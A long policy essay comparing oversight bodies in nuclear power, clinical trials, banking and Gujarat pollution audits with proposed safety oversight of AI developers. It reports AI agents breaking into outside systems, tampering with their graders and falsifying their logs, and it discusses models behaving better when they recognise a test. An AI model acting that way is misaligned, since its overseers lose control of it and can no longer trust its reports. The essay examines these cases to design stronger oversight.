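5. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information before publication, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers are able to judge.

The case for attestation is reasonable, because an engineer may misremember a date or know only part of the story, and a report that repeats the mistake would be unfair to the company. But OpenAI could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, so it doesn't need the power to keep an accurate statement out of the report.

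The first step is the more serious obstacle because the engineer has to accept that OpenAI will learn of the approach. After the October dismissals, some employees will surely decide not to take that risk. Employees at Millstone could approach Little Harbor more discreetly.

### Critics of the programme and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

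The three dismissed researchers also see the programme as a step back. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. He asked colleagues why the talks were needed, and nobody had a good answer.

Thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most important criticism. An assessor can learn a great deal about a model's behaviour without finding out whether managers delayed a release when their own rules required it. Checking whether a company follows its own rules is closer to what outside reviewers did for the regulators at Millstone and Novartis, and to an audit in the ordinary sense.

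OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also has a process for supplying statements about things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

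The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with the company, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

The projects may still be useful, because assessors who can query unreleased models and read their raw reasoning should find problems that nobody could find from outside. Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If OpenAI grants the intended access, Transluce will be able to study more models and examine whether and how test results affect release decisions. Transluce will also publish which requests for further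 access OpenAI accepted and which it declined, giving outsiders some evidence of whether the relationship is deepening.

### State laws and lawsuits

Everything described so far depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI could end its pilots, and Anthropic could take back METR's laptops, without breaking the accord in a way a court would punish.

Illinois has a firmer rule in SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits from 2028, so a covered developer could not drop its auditor after an unwelcome report. Two California measures address gaps in the accord. SB 813 deals with private organisations that verify AI developers' safety measures, and AB 1405 deals with the registration and conduct of AI auditors.

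States can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not show an assessor, but it usually takes years.

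Timing is a problem for the yearly Illinois audits too. Christiano noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, or by around March 2028. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. He also thinks the first six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. If he is even roughly right, a yearly audit could describe models the company had already replaced several times.

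## How the bodies compare in power and independence

The table briefly answers the six questions for each body. AI developers have two rows, one for committees of directors and one for visiting evaluators, because the two have little in common.

| Body | Who created it? | Who sits on it? | What does it see? | What can it do? | Who enforces its findings? | How did it perform when tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
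| Off-site review committee (US nuclear) | The utility, under its licence or quality assurance programme | Senior experts, mostly from the industry | Plant reports, and audits it directs | Advise an executive | Company executives | Davis-Besse's board did not catch the corrosion |
| Little Harbor at Millstone | The utility, on the NRC's order | Consultants whom the utility proposed and the NRC approved | The whole site, and employees in interviews | Make recommendations to the utility and the NRC at once | The NRC, which kept the reactors shut | The work environment improved, though not only because of Little Harbor |
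| Data monitoring committee | The sponsor, usually by choice | Doctors and a statistician, usually the sponsor's choice | Unblinded interim results | Recommend continuing, changing or stopping | The sponsor | Mixed: the torcetrapib trial stopped, VIGOR ran to its end |
| Independent review organization | The drug company, under a settlement | A firm the company hires, unless HHS-OIG objects | Company systems and samples of transactions | Report to the company, which sends HHS-OIG a copy | HHS-OIG, through penalties or exclusion | Novartis made improper charity donations while under an agreement |
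| Bank risk committee | The bank, under federal law | Directors, of whom only the chair must be independent | Reports from the chief risk officer and managers | Approve risk policies | The full board and the Federal Reserve | Silicon Valley Bank's committee heard of breached limits and did not make managers cut the risk |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | Directors of its nonprofit | Presumably staff reports, plus Transluce's full findings | Require safeguards or halt a release | The nonprofit's board, perhaps Delaware's attorney general | No publicly known test |
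| Embedded assessors | AI developers, by agreement | Staff of outside research organisations | What each agreement allows | Publish findings, subject to redactions | Nobody, apart from public opinion | METR's first report at Anthropic appeared without much of its best evidence |

### Advice and binding power

Only the two committees of directors can make a binding decision. The banks' experience gives little reason to think the others would do better with a veto. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee had binding powers and did not use them. Pfizer ended the torcetrapib trial on the recommendation of a committee that could only advise.

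A veto doesn't make timid members more willing to object. It may make them less willing, because someone who blocks a profitable plan shares the blame if the plan turns out to have been safe, while an adviser can voice a doubt with less risk. Binding power is most useful to a body that already objects and faces managers who would otherwise go ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows whether this describes its committee.

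### The sanction behind the advice

Little Harbor and the Davis-Besse review board could only advise, but Northeast Utilities had to answer Little Harbor's recommendations while the NRC kept the company's reactors shut down. Firms generally take advice more seriously when a regulator can make it expensive to ignore.

The RECOVERY trial is an exception, because its investigators followed their committee's advice within a day although no regulator threatened them. They had no product to sell, so they had little to lose by stopping. Sanctions are therefore unnecessary when the people receiving advice lose nothing by following it, but oversight matters most when the advice goes against their interests.

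A regulator also has to be willing to act. The Federal Reserve had ample power over Silicon Valley Bank but did not use it in time.

### Who prepares the information

Most of these bodies read reports written by the company's staff. Data monitoring committees have the best arrangement, at least where an independent statistician prepares the figures, because managers never see the report and so can't tone it down.

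Overseers can still miss a danger when they have a separate source of information. The NRC had its own inspector at Davis-Besse, and he missed the danger there too. And insiders do sometimes provide good information. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank reported its breached limits until managers changed the model.

Insiders' reports are least reliable when the truth would force the company to do something costly. A part-time body could not collect all the facts itself, but it only needs to check a few of those reported to it, independently and without managers knowing in advance which ones.

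### Appointment rules and shared assumptions

Appointment rules mostly concern money and employment. They can keep a contractor off a committee but can't ensure that any member will question what the whole profession believes. VIGOR's committee consisted of outside specialists, but none was a cardiologist. The NRC's staff had no stake in FirstEnergy's profits, yet shared the industry's mistaken belief about boric acid.

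The torcetrapib trial seems to contradict this. Its committee members may well have shared the hope that the drug would protect the heart, but they still recommended stopping the trial because they could compare deaths in the two groups of patients. No appointment rule could have given them that evidence. A nuclear review board has no identical second reactor for comparison, so it depends much more on having a member who thinks differently. Little Harbor had such a member, Billie Garde, a frequent critic of the NRC, but the NRC's order did not require anyone like her.

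### The company usually picks and pays its reviewer

In nearly every row of the table, the organisation under review pays for the review and has a large say in who carries it out. The practical reasons for this are that the company knows what expertise it needs and that taxpayers don't have to bear the cost.

Economists have long suspected that the arrangement corrupts reviews anyway. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies paid the other. The gap between their ratings was larger where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agencies could have differed in other ways. Duflo and her three co-authors tested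 the point directly with an experiment.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state pollution regulator. Originally, the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

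As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

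The regulator made little use of the reports. Manufacturers complained that it had never done anything with them and went to court to end the scheme, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). They lost in 2010, when the Gujarat High Court told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

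1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

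Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect any check. For both systems, the researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was probably true.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
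| Colleges' readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors usually reported readings just inside the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. Some dishonesty evidently remained, since auditors still reported far more factories just under the limit for airborne particles than the colleges did.

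### The effect on pollution

The researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories about six months after the last audit visits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The average reduction also came from only a few factories, which were the dirtiest ones. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A handful of very high readings under the old rules made the estimated fall larger, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. They thought the high readings were genuine because the factories that produced them had long records of breaking the rules.

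How the regulator responded to violations probably explains the pattern. For readings more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a factory's electricity, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

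The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice. All four researchers belong to J-PAL.

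### How far the result applies to safety boards

The experiment is strong evidence that a company's control over its reviewer can ruin a review, even when the reviewer must be certified and change clients regularly. The same audit firms in Gujarat became much more honest when their incentives changed. This is evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

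The study can't show which part of the reform produced the results, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, so the bonus probably helped. The parts also seem to depend on one another. Without the repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the numbers, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. A regulator that copied only the central fund should not expect the same result.

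Applying the reform to a safety board would face larger obstacles. A second person can measure the same waste water ten days later, but nobody can run a similar check on whether a nuclear board was right that maintenance standards were slipping. A bonus for accuracy would require someone to know the right answer already. Qualified reviewers are also scarcer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year that could all do much the same job, whereas few people can judge a reactor or a rare disease, and they need time to learn about each one. The researchers suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to get to know a client.

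The Gujarat auditors had invented readings or failed to take them, whereas there is no sign that the board at Davis-Besse hid anything. Paying the board's members from a central fund would have removed a possible reason for silence, but it would not have improved their knowledge of how fast boric acid corrodes steel.

The independent review organization, which tests samples of transactions against written rules, is the closest match among the bodies in the table. HHS-OIG could assign these firms itself and have a second firm repeat a fifth of their tests. The case for doing the same with review boards and data monitoring committees is weaker, although a regulator could still appoint and pay them itself on general grounds.

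### Why it is hard to measure whether oversight works

The researchers in Gujarat could measure pollution at hundreds of factories. A safety board's effect is harder to measure because the accidents it exists to prevent are rare, and those it does prevent leave no record.

Suppose a plant without a board has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a good board halves the risk. In an industry of 100 plants, the chance of ten years without a serious accident would then be 37% if no plant had a board and 61% if they all did. An accident-free decade is therefore only weak evidence that boards work. If half the plants had boards, researchers would need about 900 years of data, covering nearly 70 accidents, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

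Regulators and companies therefore count other things, such as complaints, audit findings or overdue repairs. These are common enough to analyse but hard to interpret. A rise in reported concerns can mean that a plant is getting worse or that its staff are no longer afraid to report problems. The second explanation is probably the right one for Millstone.

The effect of outside oversight is also hard to judge because regulators impose it on the worst performers, such as Millstone. These companies started out worse than others, so comparing them with other companies makes oversight look useless, while comparing them with their own past tends to make it look more effective than it is.

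The second error is to credit overseers with the improvement that normally follows a very bad year. If 100 equally safe plants each average ten serious findings a year, with some variation by luck, the unluckiest five will have about 17 each in a given year. If the regulator then orders outside oversight for those five, they will probably average about ten the next year, an improvement of some 40%, even if the overseers do nothing. Real plants do differ in safety, and Millstone's troubles went back years, so luck can't explain everything there.

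Voluntary oversight has the opposite bias and can look more effective than it is. The Safety Directors Forum lists a company's "appetite" for independent oversight as one factor in how it sets up its oversight team. Companies that want criticism are likely to build the strongest teams, and they would probably be safer than average even without them. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks' risk functions has the same problem.

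Random assignment removes these biases, so the Gujarat result is much clearer than anything from nuclear power or banking. Few regulators would leave a dangerous reactor without oversight for an experiment, but they could randomise smaller things, such as which plants' boards must attend an outage. They could then compare how many defects each group of boards found.

A regulator could also test boards directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Nobody should plant a real fault in a reactor, but a regulator could slip a flawed safety evaluation into a board's papers, provided it withdrew the document before anyone relied on it. This would measure whether members notice a problem, but would reveal much less about whether they would challenge an executive who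 wanted to keep the reactor running.

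## Which features would transfer to AI developers

AI developers could copy most of the features that worked elsewhere by changing their own rules, but few had done so before the White House accord. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90% for a board committee responsible for AI safety, and no other developer scored above 25%. Microsoft had the highest score for independent internal audit, at 50%. The scores reflect written policies, so actual practice may have been better or worse.

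### Analysts who work for the committee

In a well-run clinical trial, an independent statistician prepares the figures. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a few technical staff whom the board's safety committee hires, pays and can dismiss. They would need to be able to read training logs and run tests without managers' permission.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI had part of this structure in 2024. One team measured whether models were becoming dangerous, and a Safety Advisory Group decided which cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. But the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, so the board relied on his appointees for the information it needed to restrain him.

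Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, models his remedy on independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed's money does not come from Congress. Under Caputo's proposal, an AI developer's board would have to ratify appointments to the safety groups, and the groups' members would be protected against removal. The company would also set aside money for their work regardless of its own growth. This funding would be less effective if members owned company shares, because they would still lose money when a release was delayed.

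Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would give much of this work to internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model. He acknowledges in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on how well they spot ineffective practices. Capture is the most serious of these problems, and Caputo's protections against removal would help with it.

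*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between internal audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of how the company makes decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but their results go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay valid longer because committees and approval rules change slowly.

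That distinction partly answers the objection that AI develops too fast for auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who tested one model a year would miss about two releases in three. A yearly audit could still establish whether managers followed the company's release rules for every model.

Companies also object that auditors would see trade secrets. This objection is weak for analysts the company employs, because the company already trusts its engineers with the same secrets. It is stronger for outsiders who may later work for a competitor. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long they have it, or having them work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for sensitive material. These measures protect secrets while the auditors work, but the company and the auditors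 still have to agree on what the auditors may publish.

### A head of safety with a second line to the board

Like a bank's chief risk officer, a head of safety at an AI developer would need to report to both the chief executive and a board committee. They would also need to take part in the meetings where managers plan training runs and releases, and to meet the committee regularly without other managers present. The company should need the committee's consent to dismiss the head of safety.

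*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored developers on having an executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Only Anthropic documented such a position, and it scored 75%.

Several developers have routes for escalating problems. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. Under Google DeepMind's policy, response plans go to internal councils when a model reaches an alert threshold. A threshold works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for, whereas a head of safety who met the committee every month could also raise worries that no test had yet captured.

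The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, according to Gomez and colleagues. The code lets companies choose who does the checking, so they could give the job to someone who answers only to the chief executive.

### Outside monitoring of how staff concerns are treated

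Little Harbor's work at Millstone would be among the easiest features to copy. An AI developer would hire an outside firm to interview staff from every department once or twice a year and ask the same questions each time. The firm would also review disciplinary action against anyone who had raised a safety concern. Employees would need to be able to contact the firm without telling the company.

The usual objections mostly do not apply to staff interviews. Interviewers can find out whether engineers are afraid of their managers without understanding how a model works, so the shortage of qualified AI experts hardly matters. They also have little need to see trade secrets, and a few hours of interviews would not slow a training run.

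No AI developer is publicly known to have hired a firm for this purpose. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly study models and the risks they pose. In 2023, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier proposed in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company's ethics board could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Such a board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, so an employee could show it confidential material with less risk of a damaging leak. But they warned that the role was delicate and "could easily make things worse".

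An outside monitor could expose the person who complained. If only five people work on a safety test, their manager can probably guess which of them criticised it. The monitor should therefore publish results only for large groups, and ask employees before raising a case that would identify them.

### Signed board certifications

Novartis's directors had to sign a yearly statement about the company's compliance programme and tell the government how they had checked it. Directors of an AI developer could sign a similar statement before each major release. It should cover facts they can check, such as whether the company completed the tests its policy required and whether anyone objected to the release in writing. A statement that "this model is safe" would be much less useful, because a director could sign it honestly without having checked anything.

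None of the four promises in the White House accord requires a director to sign such a statement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the nearest published proposal, which is that a named person should answer for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The record would cover releases and earlier decisions, including which incidents the company classed as minor. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

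Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing to treat the sickest. They therefore propose that reviewers judge whether the person considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than whether the decision turned out well.

A signed statement could have legal force even without a new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than what an industry normally does. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A developer that signed a false account of its tests would be in a worse position than that owner. Company lawyers know this, so they will press for vague wording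 unless someone else writes the form.

### A trial-style charter for a long training run

AI developers already set some stopping thresholds in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate. But the companies could update these policies, and a threshold offers little protection if managers can change it after seeing the results.

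A charter like those used in clinical trials would fix the thresholds for one training run before it began. Suppose a developer plans to train an AI agent by reinforcement learning for 120 days. A "serious incident" means that the agent tries to leave its permitted environment, tampers with the system that grades it, or hides what it has done. The charter could read as follows:

| Subject | Terms |
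|---|---|
| Data reviewed | All reported incidents; 3,000 randomly chosen training episodes for each review; tests of dangerous capabilities; gaps in monitoring; unresolved staff concerns |
| Analyst | A small team that the board's safety committee hires, with direct access to logs that neither the model nor the training staff can edit |
| Timing | A review after each fifth of the planned computing, and an emergency review whenever the run crosses a threshold |
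| Threshold for access | One confirmed break-in to an outside system |
| Threshold for incidents | Eight or more serious incidents among the 3,000 episodes |
| Threshold for capability | A test score above the range the company forecast before the run |
| Time allowed | The run pauses at any threshold; the analyst has three days to report and the committee two more to decide |
| Decision-maker | The committee; the chief executive can appeal to the full board, but the run stays paused meanwhile |
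| Record | The committee publishes the date and substance of each decision after the run, and gives an outside evaluator the reasons for any override |

The threshold of eight comes from the same kind of calculation as a trial's stopping boundary. Suppose the developer's previous model caused one serious incident per 1,000 episodes. If the new model is no worse, 3,000 episodes should contain about three incidents. They would contain eight or more by chance 1.2% of the time, so about 6% of runs with five reviews would produce a false alarm. If the true rate has tripled, a single review has a 68% chance of detecting the increase, and two reviews have about a 90% chance.

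The capability threshold resembles a proposal in *Certified Safe* (2024) that inspectors compare a model's progress during training with estimates made beforehand. Poor forecasts would slow the developer down, giving it a reason to make accurate ones. Surprising progress is also a sensible reason to pause, because the developer may have designed its safeguards for a weaker model.

Pausing seems affordable. If the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it costs $4.8 million a day and $576 million in total. A five-day pause would waste at most $24 million, about 4% of the total. False alarms from the incident threshold would cost about $1.4 million per run on average. Managers would probably worry more about falling five days behind a competitor, but an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack can delay a company for much longer.

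Reviews during training are also necessary because a test at the end may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluations, but the dates support it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Under the charter, an analyst outside the training team would have had to examine the May reports by a deadline, provided the engineers had logged what they saw.

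### Where the charter breaks down

The two groups of patients in a clinical trial differ only in their treatment, but when the charter compares a new model with an old one, the new model may also face harder tasks that offer more opportunities to misbehave. The analyst could reduce this problem by giving both models the same 3,000 tasks. That would show whether the new model behaves worse, but not which part of its training is responsible. To find that out, the developer would have to train a second model without the suspected part. Training it at full size could double the cost, and a smaller copy may not behave the same way.

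Counting incidents is also harder than counting deaths. Suppose an agent opens a file outside its assigned folder. One reader may call this an attempt to escape and another a harmless mistake. If the first reader counts ten incidents in the sample and the second counts five, the run pauses or continues depending on who read the sample. The charter could include worked examples and require disputed cases to be counted as incidents, but people will still disagree about behaviour that nobody foresaw. If anyone changes the definition during the run, the committee should see the count under both definitions. This would also have helped Silicon Valley Bank's directors.

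A random sample will usually miss rare events, however carefully people read it. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found its four break-ins, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about an 8% chance of including any of them. The analyst therefore also needs software that searches every transcript for signs of trouble, and people to check what it flags.

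Unlike the sponsor of a blinded trial, an AI developer sees all the data, because its engineers have to watch the training run continuously to keep it working. If they notice incidents rising, they may adjust the training to lower the count. The agent may then stop misbehaving, or it may only learn to misbehave in ways the monitors do not detect. The analyst could keep some tests secret from the training team and compare the results with those from the tests the team knows about. This would restore a little of the separation that a blinded trial has, provided the team never trained on the secret tests.

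The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing finished models. Medicine has no equivalent, because a drug works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. The charter helps somewhat by using episodes from actual training, but a capable model may know that people read those too. During the summer's incidents, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the system that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The charter therefore requires logs that the model cannot edit, though even accurate logs can't show the committee how the model would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

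A result below the thresholds is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a good result in a drug trial. The charter is more useful as an alarm, because one confirmed break-in is a reason to stop regardless of what the comparison group would have done. To decide whether to continue after a pause, the committee could ask the developer for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer would then have to explain why the incidents do not matter or how it has prevented more of them, and could not rely only on good results from the next sample.

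### Standards for the outside reviewers

The White House accord sets no audit methods, so critics can reasonably ask what standards an auditor would use. Financial auditors follow shared rules on what they must examine and which clients they may accept, and several proposals would create similar rules for AI.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a small independent body, not yet created, that would define what counts as a completed review. It would also manage a fund to which all participating developers contributed, so that no developer paid its own reviewers. If companies write the standards together, as the accord envisages, they will be tempted to require only what they already do.

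A standards board could start with independence rules, because these do not depend on testing methods, which are still immature. It could already settle a dispute over evaluators' commercial ties. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They are right, given how much the Gujarat auditors' honesty depended on who chose and paid them. These evaluators may also gain if the rule excludes large consulting firms, but that is not a good reason to reject it.

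Strict rules would make a shortage of reviewers worse. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents it receives. Six people can't review everything, but they can choose their own sample of the company's claims to check.

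Sharing reviewers between developers would also help. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board could work for more than one company and build up expertise by doing so. Developers would worry about reviewers carrying secrets between competitors. Separate teams and a waiting period before anyone moves to a competing client would reduce that risk, but would also leave fewer of the already scarce reviewers available.

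### A permission that someone outside can withhold

The nuclear regulator could make Millstone's owner listen because it could keep the reactors shut. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no AI laboratory has said who outside the company can stop anything.

A company could give a board the power to make binding decisions by contract. Schuett and colleagues describe an ethics board that is a separate legal entity and whose decisions bind the company. Their main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust, several years in advance, so the company can't quickly cut off the money after a decision it dislikes.

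Schuett and colleagues would also forbid removing members over their decisions. They think members should have technical, ethical and legal expertise, and that a part-time board might not have time to review risk management properly. They expect few companies to accept a powerful external board, because it would take power from managers.

Advisory ethics boards have a poor record. In 2022, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Google closed its AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Members who resign can embarrass a company, but they lose any influence over what it does next.

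Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a supervisor inside each developer the power to stop three things:

- a training run above a set amount of computing;
- the release of a model above a set level of capability;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

Concerns would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. This covers more of the danger than requiring approval for public release alone, because a model used only by its developer can still cause harm.

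The contract would be weakest when a lot was at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing a stop that could set its work back by years could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another country. Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of defying a board's decision would be liability for breach of contract. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might decide to pay the damages.

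Competition makes developers reluctant to sign, since one that accepts a stop alone may fall behind without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, as some treaties do. That protects the first to sign, but one large developer could still refuse and gain an advantage whenever the others had to stop. A national law would bind that developer too, though not its foreign competitors.

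Few people who propose company-level bodies think these could replace a regulator. Caputo says external regulation would still be necessary even if developers adopted his whole plan, because democratic oversight serves the public better. Schuett and colleagues call an ethics board one mechanism among several, not "a silver bullet". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, of Anthropic, wants qualified third parties to test models and a government agency to be able to block or withdraw those that pose unacceptable risk. He compares this to mandatory aircraft inspections.

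Kierans and colleagues suggest voluntary certification for when mandatory licensing is politically difficult. A federal body would certify developers that documented their safety decisions properly, and certification would cap their liability for an accident. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators. The cap would give developers a financial reason to apply, but it would also leave victims of a very large accident without full compensation. Unless the certifier was strict, it would also reduce developers' incentive to prevent such accidents.

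A mandatory review can still be weak if the reviewer cannot refuse approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so developers would benefit whenever CAISI was short of staff.

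The opposite rule, that a model must wait until the agency has finished, could keep a safe and useful model off the market for months. A reasonable compromise would let the agency extend its deadline once, if it publishes its reasons, and charge developers for the staff it needs. The agency would also need the power to block a release, because otherwise a developer would have little reason to fear a longer review.
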